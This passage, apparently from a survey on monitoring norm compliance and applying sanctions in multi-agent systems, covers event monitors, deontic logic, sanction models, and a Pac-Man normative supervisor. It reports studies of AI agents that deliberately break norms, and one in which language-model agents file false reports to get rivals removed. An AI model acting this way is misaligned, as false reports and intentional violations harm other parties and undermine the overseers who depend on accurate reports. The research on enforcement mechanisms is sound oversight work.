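T-NORM takes its events as given. Modgil, Oren and colleagues, in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, focus more on where events come from. In their example, a buyer must pay for goods within seven days of hearing that they are in stock. If the monitoring program relies on one party to report the payment, the seller can withhold the report and have the buyer sanctioned, or the buyer can report a payment that was never made.

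Their architecture therefore requires the parties to agree in advance which observable facts count as activating, fulfilling or violating each norm, and whom they trust to report those facts. For example, a bank could report the payment. These trusted observers report to a "monitor", which in this design is a reasoner. The monitor reports violations to a "manager", which imposes the sanctions.

The reasoner represents each norm as a small network of five states: abstract (the norm before it applies to anyone), activated, violated, not violated and expired. Reports from the observers move an instance from one state to the next. Modgil and colleagues tested this on an aerospace contract that gives a service site seven days to repair an engine. The prototype compresses each day into a minute:

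- At 13:00 the repair order arrives and activates the obligation. One tick later the instance moves to "not violated", because the deadline is still ahead.
- In one scenario, the site reports the repair at 13:04. The instance expires from the "not violated" state, so the reasoner records it as fulfilled.
- In another, no report has come by 13:08. The instance moves to "violated" and then expires.

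The reasoner must check for violations before it checks for expiry. Modgil and colleagues give the example of a traffic warden who must ticket or tow an illegally parked car before leaving the scene. If the warden leaves without doing either, the same event both violates the obligation and ends it. A reasoner that checked for expiry first would end the obligation while it was still marked "not violated" and treat it as fulfilled.

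In the repair scenarios, a message from the service site counts as proof of the repair. The paper calls this choice unwise, because the site could send the message without repairing the engine. The telephone company would make the same mistake if it accepted the agent's own note that it had acknowledged a complaint. It would get better evidence from the outgoing mail server.

### Why some verdicts have to wait

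The "not violated" state fails to distinguish an engine that the site has already repaired from one that nobody has looked at six days before the deadline. In the published algorithm, the reasoner even reports compliance to the manager when the obligation first enters this state, one tick after the order arrives.

Governatori's test for violating an achievement obligation such as N1 covers the whole period in which the obligation is in force. On Tuesday, with a complaint from Monday still unanswered, that period is not over, so N1 is neither fulfilled nor violated yet. The reasoner therefore needs a third verdict, "pending".

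A prohibition such as N2 has the reverse problem. The company can violate it at any moment while the complaint is open. Under the definition in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020), the company can fulfil it only when the complaint closes.

Researchers who monitor business processes split "pending" in two. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts from the field of runtime verification:

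| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporarily violated | not satisfied so far, but later events can change that | N1, before the acknowledgement |
| Temporarily satisfied | satisfied so far, but later events can change that | N2, while the complaint is open and nobody has tried to collect |
| Permanently violated | no later event can put it right | N2, after one debt-collection step |
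| Permanently satisfied | no later event can break it | N1 for one complaint, after the acknowledgement |

The first two verdicts are both pending, but the first requires the agent to act, while the second only requires it to keep refraining. If the case ended immediately, only the first would become a real violation.

The term "temporarily violated" is misleading, because nobody has done anything wrong yet. In an example from *Object-Centric Behavioral Constraints* (2017), when a customer places an order, the seller must arrange a delivery, pick the item and wrap it, so three constraints become temporarily violated at once. If a manager received an alarm for each one, they would soon ignore the alarms.

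### Automata and the event calculus

De Giacomo and colleagues compute the four verdicts by translating each constraint into a finite automaton, which reads one event at a time and moves between states. A state is "accepting" if the constraint would be satisfied were the trace to end there. For example, suppose there is a single complaint and an acknowledgement must follow it. The automaton starts in an accepting state, moves to a non-accepting one when the complaint arrives, and moves to a final accepting state when the agent acknowledges it.

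The program gets the verdict from the current state and the states reachable from it. If the current state is non-accepting but some path leads to an accepting one, the constraint is temporarily violated. If no such path exists, the violation is permanent. The two kinds of satisfaction work the same way, with accepting and non-accepting states swapped.

This method depends on treating the trace as finite. Standard linear temporal logic describes infinite runs, in which an acknowledgement could always still come. A complaints case eventually closes, and the temporary verdicts then become final. Waiting for the case to close would be too late for N1, so the program also has to feed the deadline into the automaton as an event. If the deadline comes before the acknowledgement, the automaton moves to a state from which it cannot reach an accepting state.

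An automaton built for several norms together can also detect an unavoidable violation earlier than separate automata can. Suppose one norm requires a refund after a certain kind of complaint, and another forbids refunds on the customer's account. When the complaint arrives, each norm on its own is still pending, but the combined automaton already reports a permanent violation because no continuation can satisfy both.

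An earlier tool by Maggi, Montali and colleagues, described in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*, coloured the states of such automata to show the verdicts. De Giacomo and colleagues proved this approach correct. They also use a more expressive logic, LDLf, in which one constraint can refer to the verdict on another. N3 is such a constraint because it takes effect only after N1 is permanently violated.

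Montali, Maggi and colleagues (2013), in *Monitoring business constraints with the event calculus*, instead use the event calculus in their tool Mobucon EC. The event calculus is a logic of events and "fluents", which are properties that events can switch on and off. The tool treats the status of a constraint as a fluent. For example, a complaint switches on "N1 is pending for this customer", and an acknowledgement switches it off and switches on "N1 is satisfied for this customer".

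The calculus's main advantage over the automata is that it attaches a time to every event, so a designer can write "within 48 hours" directly. The basic version of Declare, the constraint language behind Mobucon EC, can express only the order of events. Montali and colleagues extended it to cover delays, deadlines, and activities that last for some time.

Mobucon EC also keeps monitoring after a violation. It records the violation against a single instance of the constraint and continues to track the other instances. Some logic-based monitors treat a violation as a contradiction and stop at the first one, so they miss any later violations if the agent keeps running.

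### A week in the complaints inbox

The table below follows the complaints agent through two cases, in a week without public holidays. Each row gives the status of every instance after the event. A dash means the instance does not exist yet.

| Time | Event | N1, Ana | N2, Ana | N3, Ana | N1, Ben | N2, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:10 | Ana disputes a bill by email | pending | pending | – | – | – |
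| Tue 14:30 | Ben disputes a bill by email | pending | pending | – | pending | pending |
| Wed 10:05 | the agent acknowledges Ben's complaint | pending | pending | – | fulfilled | pending |
| Thu 00:00 | the clock passes Ana's deadline | violated | pending | pending | fulfilled | pending |
| Fri 11:20 | the agent credits Ana with 20 dollars | violated | pending | fulfilled | fulfilled | pending |
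| Mon 10:00 | the agent sends Ana's bill to a debt collector | violated | violated | fulfilled | fulfilled | pending |
| Tue 16:00 | the agent closes Ben's resolved complaint | violated | violated | fulfilled | fulfilled | fulfilled |

On Wednesday, the reasoner needs data showing whose complaint the agent has acknowledged. If the monitor reported only that the agent had sent an acknowledgement, the reasoner could easily match it to Ana's complaint, which is older, and miss the violation on Thursday.

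Without clock ticks, the reasoner would not detect Thursday's violation until Friday at 11:20, when the next event arrives. By then, more than a day of the five-day period for the credit would have passed.

Suppose the agent acknowledges Ana's complaint on Friday afternoon. Nothing in the table changes, even though on Governatori's reading of the code the company still owed her the acknowledgement. To track this duty, the reasoner would have to open another instance on Thursday. In T-NORM, the designer would need to write another norm, because its fulfilment rule accepts only acts before the deadline.

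The systems would also disagree if the agent sent Ana's bill to a second debt collector on Monday afternoon. Modgil and colleagues let some instances switch between violated and respected. Their example is a duty to drive on the left, which is violated whenever the driver is on the right and respected again when the driver moves back. An instance of N2 built this way would produce two violations. In Alvarez-Napagao's final life cycle, an instance can become violated only once, so the second referral would go unnoticed unless the system had created a new instance. Whoever writes the norms should decide in advance whether a repeat counts as a new violation, especially if each violation carries a fine.

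### Speed and scale

Most of these papers show that a design works, and few measure how fast it runs. Fornara and colleagues tested T-NORM with a Java prototype, translating the norms into production rules by hand, and report no timings. Modgil and colleagues ran four short scenarios on a prototype that updates once a second. Ly, Maggi and colleagues (2015) compared compliance monitors by the functions they offer and applied three existing tools to two realistic data sets.

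Montali and colleagues tested how Mobucon EC scales, using randomly generated constraints and traces. They also applied it to maritime safety, where the constraints describe how ships may behave while crossing a given area.

The most detailed measurements come from Alvarez-Napagao, who connected a rule engine to a server for the online game World of Warcraft. The server ran 450 automated players that bought things, gathered resources and fought at random. They produced about 14,400 events per second, so the engine had about 69 microseconds to process each one. Alvarez-Napagao varied the number of norms and the complexity of their conditions, and ran 60 tests of 50,000 events for each combination on an ordinary desktop computer. These are the average times per event, in microseconds:

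| Number of norms | Simple conditions | Complex conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 177.2 | 193.5 |

The engine kept up easily with 10 norms but fell behind with 100. Even in the slowest case, it processed more than 5,000 events per second, or over 400 million a day, which is more than the number of complaints any telephone company receives.

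The benchmark varied the number of norms, but a complaints department has few norms and many open cases. According to the thesis, the average amount of computation the matching algorithm needs grows with the number of rules multiplied by the number of stored facts. Checking could therefore still be slow for a company with three norms and 50,000 open complaints, unless it removes closed cases from the working memory. T-NORM needs additional computation because it runs an OWL reasoner over its record of events every time a new event arrives.

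A reasoner that uses an automaton takes only one step per event, from the current state to the next, however long the trace has become. Building the automaton takes the most computation, since it can be far larger than the formula it comes from, but the company can do this before the agent starts work.

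## How does the reasoner work out which sanction applies?

When the complaints agent missed its deadline for Ana, the reasoner derived a new obligation to credit her 20 dollars. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when someone has broken another obligation. Such an obligation leads to a contradiction in the simplest logic of obligation, even though it looks like an ordinary conditional rule.

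### What is owed after a breach

Standard deontic logic, the first formal system of this kind, has an operator O for "it is obligatory that". If A logically implies B, then an obligation to do A implies an obligation to do B. The logic also doesn't allow the same thing to be both obligatory and forbidden.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* illustrates the problem using rules for holiday cottages. A cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. If an owner inland puts up a fence, the rules require a white fence. Because a white fence is a fence, the logic then implies that the owner must have a fence, which contradicts the ban.

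N3 has the same problem. The agent can compensate Ana for a late acknowledgement only if the acknowledgement is late, so the logic would imply that the agent ought to be late.

According to the paper, the second rule should not be treated as an exception to the first, as in "no fences, except white ones". Painting the fence white is the least the owner can do to put things right, but the fence remains undesirable. The fraud exception to N2 is different because it lifts the prohibition, so there is no violation to record. If the company wrote N3 as an exception, its agent could choose between answering customers and paying them 20 dollars, and late acknowledgements would no longer be recorded as violations.

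The paper's own solution uses answer set programming, with a penalty for any answer set in which there is a fence and no obligation to make it white. The seaside exception must appear in this rule as well as in the ban, because a legal fence can be any colour. The encoding also discards every answer set in which the agent does something forbidden, so once the fence is up, the ban is no longer among the conclusions and remains only as a penalty. This is enough for a program choosing its next action, but a program that must report the violation needs a notation that keeps the broken obligation.

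### Reparation chains

Defeasible deontic logic keeps it by means of the operator ⊗, which Governatori also used in his fictional privacy act. A rule with the conclusion *c*₁ ⊗ *c*₂ ⊗ *c*₃ makes *c*₁ obligatory. If the agent violates *c*₁, it must do *c*₂, and if it violates that too, it must do *c*₃. N1 and N3 together become one rule:

*r*: emailedComplaint ⇒O ack ⊗ credit ⊗ report

The reasoner derives the obligation to pay the credit only after establishing that the acknowledgement was obligatory and that the agent failed to send it. On Monday, it therefore derives nothing about a credit for Ana's complaint. When Wednesday ends without an acknowledgement, it moves to the next obligation in the chain, which is to pay the credit. If the agent doesn't pay in time either, the reasoner records a second violation and moves to the last obligation, the report to a supervisor.

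The contradiction does not arise, because the agent must pay only if it is already late, and the rule does not require it to be late.

To decide whether the agent has made amends, a checker has to work through the chain in the other direction. Governatori writes Comp(*o*) for the set of obligations that compensate for a violation of *o*. The violation is compensated if Comp(*o*) is not empty, every obligation in it has come into force, and the agent has either not violated that obligation or has violated it and compensated for that violation. The definition is recursive, so the status of the acknowledgement can depend on the last link:

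| What the agent does | Acknowledgement | Credit | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| acknowledges in time | fulfilled | – | – |
| is late, pays the credit | violated, compensated | fulfilled | – |
| is late, pays nothing, reports the case | violated, compensated | violated, compensated | fulfilled |
| is late, pays nothing, reports nothing | violated | violated | violated |

In the third row, Ana has received neither an acknowledgement nor any money, yet the violation counts as compensated because a supervisor has heard about it. A checker looking for weak compliance, which requires only that the agent compensate for every violation, would pass this trace. The recursion works correctly, but the chain wrongly treats an internal report as amends to a customer. If the report is only meant to start an inquiry, the company should put it in a separate norm. It should also give the report a deadline.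 N3 has none, so a reasoner could not reach the result in the fourth row while the case was open.

The regulator, ACMA, and the company may also differ on what makes amends. N1 comes from ACMA, while N3 is the company's own rule. Paying Ana 20 dollars may settle the matter under company policy, but ACMA could still issue a warning. A reasoner that reports to both the company and ACMA would need to track compensation separately for each.

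### A second norm, triggered by the violation

The company can also leave N1 unchanged and write a second norm that becomes active when N1 is violated. This is more flexible than a chain because the second norm can bind someone else, such as a supervisor who must impose a fine. But the reasoner then needs a way to refer to the violation.

Early systems marked a state of the world only as "in violation" or not. Later ones also recorded the number identifying the violated norm, but that doesn't distinguish repeated violations of the same norm. A tenant who misses the rent for May and June has violated one norm twice. If the tenant then pays one month's rent, a single marker for that norm can't show that one violation has been settled and the other remains.

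Mellema and Dignum's *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* solves this with violation modalities, which are operators that label each violation with the norm, the agent, the time from which the norm applied, and the time of the violation. It uses separate operators for doing something forbidden and for failing to do something required. For a failure, the definition compares the number of deadlines with the number of payments, so a tenant who pays two months in advance commits no violation at the second deadline.

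Two more operators mark a violation as repaired or punished, again by counting. A violation counts as repaired once the number of repairs made since it occurred is at least the number of violations outstanding when it occurred. When the tenant missed May's rent, one violation was outstanding, so the first late payment repairs it. When the tenant missed June's rent, two were outstanding, so the June violation remains unrepaired until the second payment. A violation stays true at every later moment, even after it is repaired, so the telephone company could still include Ana's complaint in its annual count of late acknowledgements after paying her.

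The paper's main example is a norm that forbids littering in a plaza. Each violation activates a second norm, under which the person must pick up the litter before leaving the plaza or pay a fine. Someone who throws two cans on the ground at different times commits two violations, and the second norm applies to each. Other norms can require bystanders to call out the litterer and anyone who fails to do so. Each norm could need another to enforce it, without end, so Mellema and Dignum let a violation of a norm activate that same norm.

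They leave open how much computation the logic requires and whether a program can always decide if a formula in it holds. The labels are useful even without the logic, and a reasoner that creates a separate instance of N1 for each complaint already has most of them.

### Sanctions as facts

In both approaches so far, a sanction is just another obligation. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, give sanctions their own place in a programming language, NPL(s). A norm in this language can name the sanction rules that the program should consult if the agent fulfils the obligation, fails to fulfil it, or no longer has to. Each sanction rule can add a condition of its own. N1 and N3 might look like this:

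```
norm n1: emailed_complaint(C)
    -> obligation(agent, true, acknowledged(C), ack_deadline(C))
    if unfulfilled: s1(C) .

sanction-rule s1(C): not test_message(C)
    -> sanction(agent, credit(C,20)) .

norm n3: sanction(agent, credit(C,20))
    -> obligation(agent, true, credited(C,20), '5 days')
    if unfulfilled: s2(C) .

sanction-rule s2(C) -> sanction(agent, report_case(C)) .
```

The four parts of an obligation are the agent it binds, a condition that must stay true for the obligation to remain active, the goal, and the deadline. If the deadline for Ana's complaint passes, the engine checks s1. Her email was not a test message from the company, so the engine adds a fact, "sanction: credit 20 dollars". This fact activates n3, which turns the sanction into an obligation.

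The engine only derives facts about which sanctions apply and doesn't carry them out. In the paper's example, an agent called alice misses a deadline and the engine derives a fine. A second norm then obliges another agent, bob, to collect the fine within two seconds or be removed from the system. If bob also fails, the engine derives that he should be removed, but something outside the engine has to remove him. That could be another agent, or equipment that acts automatically, like a camera system that issues fines at red lights. Without such a component, a company could have a complete and correct record of sanctions that were never imposed.

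Yan and colleagues apply the language to myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as milk and yoghurt. A valve agent estimates the flow rate, which depends on the liquid and on whether residue has clogged the valve. The norm requires each bottle to contain the right amount, within a tolerance. When a valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the agent in charge of the filling station instructs it to adjust its estimate. After three consecutive violations, the station's agent instructs the valve to clean itself. After five violations by the same station, the plant's agent stops sending orders to the station and calls for a human to repair it.

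This has been implemented, but the paper reports no measurements of filling accuracy and leaves trials on the real plant to future work. The "sanctions" are closer to maintenance than to punishment, since the prospect of a cleaning does not make a valve fill bottles more carefully.

### Deciding whether to apply a sanction

A sanction rule can establish that a fine is due, but someone may still have good reasons not to collect it. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, treat this as a separate decision. They use "sanction" more broadly than N3 requires, for any reaction to compliance or violation that is mainly intended to promote compliance, so praise counts too. Their typology describes a sanction along six dimensions:

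| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Purpose | punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement |
| Issuer | formal (a recognised authority) or informal |
| Locus | directed at oneself or at others |
| Mode | direct, or indirect through other people's later actions |
| Polarity | positive or negative |
| Discernability | noticeable to its target or not |

Fining a power company is a formal, direct and noticeable punishment. Telling the neighbours that someone is unreliable is informal and indirect, and that person may never find out. Cleaning a clogged valve fits best under enablement or guidance, and suspending an energy broker for 30 days is incapacitation.

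The sanctioning process has five roles, and one agent can perform several of them. A detector notices violations. An evaluator decides whether to respond and how, and an executor carries out the decision. A controller then observes whether the sanction worked, and a legislator revises the norms and sanctions. The process relies on two data stores. One holds the official norms and the sanctions linked to them, and the other records what happened in past cases.

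For example, three neighbours with solar panels, John, Joseph and Mary, agree to sell at least 350 kilowatt-hours each while they are on holiday, because their broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if they sell 1,000 or more in total and only 2 cents otherwise. Mary neglects to service her panel, and it breaks down. If it produced nothing, the group earned 14 dollars instead of 52.50. John and Joseph both detect the violation. John has had good experiences with Mary and lets it go. Joseph has no history with her, so he looks at what other people do in such cases and sanctions her by warning others about her.

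Nardin and colleagues say that earlier multi-agent systems could not represent John's decision. Most linked each violation to a fixed response, or adjusted the size of a single kind of penalty. Yan and colleagues later built part of the process into their agents, with a detector, evaluator and executor but no controller or legislator. Their plant can therefore apply sanctions but has no component for checking whether they help.

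Discretion is risky in the complaints department. The company owes Ana the 20 dollars, so an evaluator working for the company has an interest in finding reasons to waive the payment, whereas John was giving up his own money. A fixed rule suits compensation owed to a customer, while discretion is easier to defend in internal matters, such as whether to suspend an agent after its first mistake.

### When a violation is justified

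Slavkovik and colleagues go further and argue that an intelligent agent should sometimes break a norm on purpose. They call every intentional violation "disobedience" and divide it by the agent's reasons and by its attitude to being seen and punished:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | sanction, and review the monitoring |
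| Justified exception | it speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help | record the violation, waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | activists openly post banned images to promote breast cancer checks | sanction, and log the protest as a reason to review the norm |
| Trolling | a car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | sanction, and ignore it when reviewing the norm |

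The paper separates the norms from an enforcement policy, which specifies the sanction for each type of violation and which arguments can reduce it. Violations that fit none of the other types count as direct disobedience. After a violation, the institution first gathers any missing information. It waives the sanction only if the agent offers a justification, the justification passes a check, and the policy permits a waiver in such cases. To pass, the justification must be relevant, fit the recorded account, and be consistent with reliable evidence.

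Suppose the complaints agent acknowledges Ana's email late because it was passing on reports that customers could not reach the emergency services. It chose to be late for a good reason, so this is a justified exception. If the mail server was down, the agent has an excuse instead, and the violation counts as unintentional. The reasoner still records a violation of N1 in both cases, whereas an exception written into the rules would have prevented the violation. This is the difference between a waiver and a written exception. If the company sees the same justification every week, it should probably add an exception to the rules.

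This is a sensible way to handle situations that no drafter foresaw, but checking the agent's justification is difficult. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost anything, so the agent's account is worth little without independent evidence, such as a log of the emergency reports and when they arrived. The paper defines where the check belongs but not how to carry it out. It also assumes that the institution makes no mistakes, and leaves appeals to future work.

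### Adjusting the size of the sanction

If drivers keep ignoring a fine, a city can raise it, and software can do the same while the system runs. Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, tested this on a simulated two-lane ring road. The city wants short journeys and few stationary cars. It imposes a speed limit, with a sanction of 0, 1, 2 or 3 units for exceeding it. Of the drivers who prefer to go fast, some will pay up to 2 units to do so, some will pay 1, and some will pay nothing. Cautious drivers prefer to go slowly.

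A Bayesian network models how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. Here it learns from the traffic whether obeying the limit helps the city reach its goals, separately for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle on the road. Each of these four situations has four possible sanctions, so there are 256 combinations to search. One strategy uses the network only to decide whether there should be more or fewer violations. Another, based on sensitivity analysis, also estimates how large the change should be.

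Across six scenarios, the strategy with sensitivity analysis took an average of 5 steps to find a good combination, and the simpler strategy took 15. The best of three search methods that ignored the network took 31. In one scenario, with mostly cautious drivers and a very low speed limit, the simpler strategy took 50 steps, while the best method that ignored the network took 29.

In that scenario, the city reached its goals only if some drivers broke the limit. In light traffic with an obstacle, the violation rate had to be between 9 and 17 percent. The limit was too strict, and a milder sanction compensated for it. Raising the limit would be better, but a system that can revise only sanctions can't do that.

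The simulation assumes that the monitor catches every violation and that drivers follow fixed preferences, so a fine higher than any driver will pay guarantees full compliance. A longer version of the work, *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020), uses an estimate of the agents' preferences. The experiments in both versions show how to find the right sanction for agents that respond to sanctions, but not whether a given agent will respond.

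### Do sanctions change behaviour?

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses answer set programming to make penalties part of an agent's planning, so that the agent can respond to them. Each norm carries a number of penalty points, from 1 to 3 in the paper's examples, and the program adds up the points for every step of a possible plan. In normal mode, the agent chooses the plan with the fewest points, then the shortest time. In an emergency, it puts time first.

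In one scenario, a self-driving car has to cross a small town. The emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points for speeding four times and entering a road marked "Do not enter". The normal plan takes 67 units and incurs no points, and the car waits for a stopped school bus. An earlier planner from the same research group looked only for the plan with the fewest steps, so when it ignored norms, its plan could have the car drive on while pedestrians were crossing. To prevent this, Tummala and Inclezan gave violations that could harm people a very high penalty, such as 50 points, and then prohibited any plan that includes such a violation. This prohibition, called regimentation, applies regardless of the number of points.

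In an emergency, the program compares penalty points only between plans that take equally long, so doubling every penalty would not change its choice. In normal mode, a single point outweighs any delay, so the size of a penalty matters only if the agent cannot avoid violations altogether. Many human drivers weigh a small fine against a long delay, but the program does not do this in either mode.

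The planner took less than half a second per problem in a domain of rooms and locked doors, compared with 2 to 3.5 seconds for the earlier planner. In the traffic domain, it took about 4 to 6 seconds when the car had six speeds to choose from, and 12 to 19 seconds with eleven. The earlier planner took less than 2 seconds on the same traffic problems, but it did not optimise the car's speed.

Slavkovik and colleagues weigh a sanction more directly against other reasons. In their worked example, an activist is deciding whether to protest openly or obey. The reasons against obeying add up to 5 and the reasons for obeying add up to 4, including 2 for avoiding a ban, so the activist is required to protest. If avoiding the ban counted for one point more, the totals would be equal and the requirement would lapse. The numbers are illustrative, and measuring them for a real agent would be much harder.

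Language-model agents have no such explicit table of penalties. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied how they behave when breaking a norm can get them removed. The agents competed in three simulated settings: advertising products on social media, answering users' questions as chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. The norms came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising rules. Agents could report one another, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated every setting 8 times.

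Half of the agents in each run were "bad". In some runs, the researchers had trained these models on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In others, the researchers prompted them to win at all costs, and two stronger versions of the prompt hinted at or openly recommended abusing the reports. A separate language model judged which agents had actually violated the norms. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 percent of agents, and tended to miss violations rather than flag ones that hadn't occurred.

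The simplest mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. Bad agents soon used it against their competitors. In the advertising and chatbot settings, those trained on harmful advice and insecure code filed many false reports without being taught to, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as quickly as bad ones. In the lake setting, the same models mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest, since removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the others. When bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, false reports eliminated most of the fishing fleet within three rounds.

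The researchers compared five mechanisms by the share of violators each removed (detections) and the share of compliant agents each removed (errors). The score below combines both rates over the whole run. A mechanism that removed agents at random would score 1.

| Mechanism | What follows a report | Lowest and highest score in 12 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | removal of the reported agent | 0.74 to 3.14 |
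| Checked | removal if a small language model confirms the violation | 0.92 to 5.07 |
| Backfire | the same check, with removal of the reporter if it fails | 0.72 to 6.83 |
| RepVote | a check only if the reporters' combined reputation is high enough | 1.25 to 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 to 4.47 |

In RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a reputation of (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*), which starts at two thirds. An agent can exploit this by mixing true and false reports, since its reputation is still 0.52 after ten of each. EscRepVote penalizes each false report more heavily than the last by replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). With *k* = 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.07, and its reports carry almost no weight.

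EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. According to the paper, the best mechanism wrongly removed half as many good agents as the naive one at the same rate of detection. Backfire scored higher against agents that abused the reports heavily, but it punished honest mistakes as severely as lies. In the advertising setting with agents told to win at all costs, it detected about as many violators as EscRepVote but had roughly twice the error rate. A designer who knows what kind of abuse to expect might still choose Backfire.

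These scores measure which agents a mechanism removes. Nardin and colleagues call removal incapacitation, and it works whether or not the agent cares about the sanction. The scores are weaker evidence about deterrence. The bad agents were instructed to follow the norms, and a single report was enough to remove them under the naive mechanism, yet they still broke the norms much more often than the good agents. The threat may have prevented some violations, but comparing removal mechanisms cannot show how many.

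## Can the reasoner stop a violation before it happens?

The reasoners described so far check an event after it has happened. To prevent a violation, a reasoner has to check the actions the agent could take next. The program lists these actions, the reasoner derives which ones comply with the norms in the current state, and the agent chooses from those. Developers now apply this idea to the tool calls of language-model agents, but it is easier to follow in a simpler agent that plays a video game.

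### Filtering the moves of a game player

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each state, and this learned mapping from states to actions is called its policy. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced the supervisor, and *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) tested it at greater length.

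Their agent plays Pac-Man, collecting food pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander at random. The game ends if a ghost catches Pac-Man. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade eating ghosts. The norm is whimsical, but it makes a good test because obeying it means giving up points.

The reasoner is SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. It has no model of the maze, so a translator has to describe each state in logical terms. Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north. Slightly simplified, SPINdle receives this:

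```
facts:   pacman(2,3)    ghost(2,5)    scared
rules:   pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5)         →C  inNorthRange

⇒O  ¬eat
         scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat)   ⇒O  ¬North
```

The first rule is a definition, marked C. The second is the norm, which has no conditions. The third applies the norm to a move the agent can make. The ghost might step south just as Pac-Man steps north, so the rules treat moving within one cell of a scared ghost as eating it. SPINdle derives that moving north is forbidden, and the supervisor deletes North from the list. Pac-Man's policy then picks the best of South, East, West and Stop.

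The translator rewrites the definitions for each state, which was faster than loading all of them at once. The rule set rarely exceeded 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average. Because the norms are separate from the policy, the researchers could change them without retraining the agent. The reasoner can also be replaced. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* rebuilt the supervisor with DLV, an answer set solver.

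For N2, a supervisor of this kind would delete "send the bill to a debt collector" while the complaint is open. Unlike a hard-coded gate, it would also apply the exception for suspected fraud and any later change to the rules.

### Choosing the least bad action

Sometimes Pac-Man stands in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, and every move, including standing still, counts as eating one of them. The supervisor then scores each action by adding the assumption that the action is obligatory and running SPINdle again. The assumption defeats the rules that forbid the action, and SPINdle's log lists them as defeated. The score is the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, and the policy chooses among the actions with the highest score. This took 45.6 milliseconds on average.

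Neufeld and colleagues took the criterion from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

Counting rules is crude because it gives every rule the same weight. A complaints agent would treat an unlawful referral to a debt collector as no worse than a missing reference number in a reply. A drafter who happened to split one prohibition into two rules would also double its weight. Penalty points like those Tummala and Inclezan give their planner would avoid both problems, but someone has to set them.

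The score can account for norms that apply only when the agent violates another norm. In one experiment, the researchers added a norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still. They replayed a recorded state in which no action complied with all the norms. Moving east or west now broke two norms and standing still broke only one, so the supervisor recommended standing still.

### What the filter achieved

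For the main tests, the researchers trained an agent on 250 games and ran 1,000 games under each set of norms. These are the results for a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 0.79 |
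| eat no ghosts, stay off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |
| eat no ghosts, stay out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 / 0 |

With the simple ban, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740, and won as often as before. Most of the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a ghost on each side. The researchers proved that Pac-Man lacks a compliant move in only one other situation, when a ghost blocks the way out of a dead end.

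Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without breaking any rule the supervisor checks. If the two enter a power pellet's cell together, the ghost becomes scared after the supervisor has approved the move, and Pac-Man eats it. A customer could likewise dispute a bill in the seconds between the check and the referral to a debt collector.

The supervisor saves a report whenever no compliant action exists. The researchers used these reports to write an extra norm that steers Pac-Man away from dangerous spots. In 100 games under the ban on eating blue ghosts, the number eaten fell from one to zero with the extra norm, which is far too small a change to show that the norm helped. In the longer tests, a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra norm.

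Another two tests lifted the ban on eating ghosts once Pac-Man had broken it, either for all ghosts or only for ghosts of the same colour. Pac-Man committed 55 and 57 violations in 1,000 games, up from about 43. Neufeld and colleagues call the increase significant and suggest that the extra rewards had taught the agent to seek out situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. Their explanation is plausible, but the increase could also be due to chance.

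### Training with the reasoner's verdicts

A filter can only react to the next move. Neufeld gives the example of an autonomous car whose route crosses private land. If the supervisor doesn't forbid entry until the car reaches the boundary, the car has to turn back, whereas a car that had learned the rule would have chosen another road at the start.

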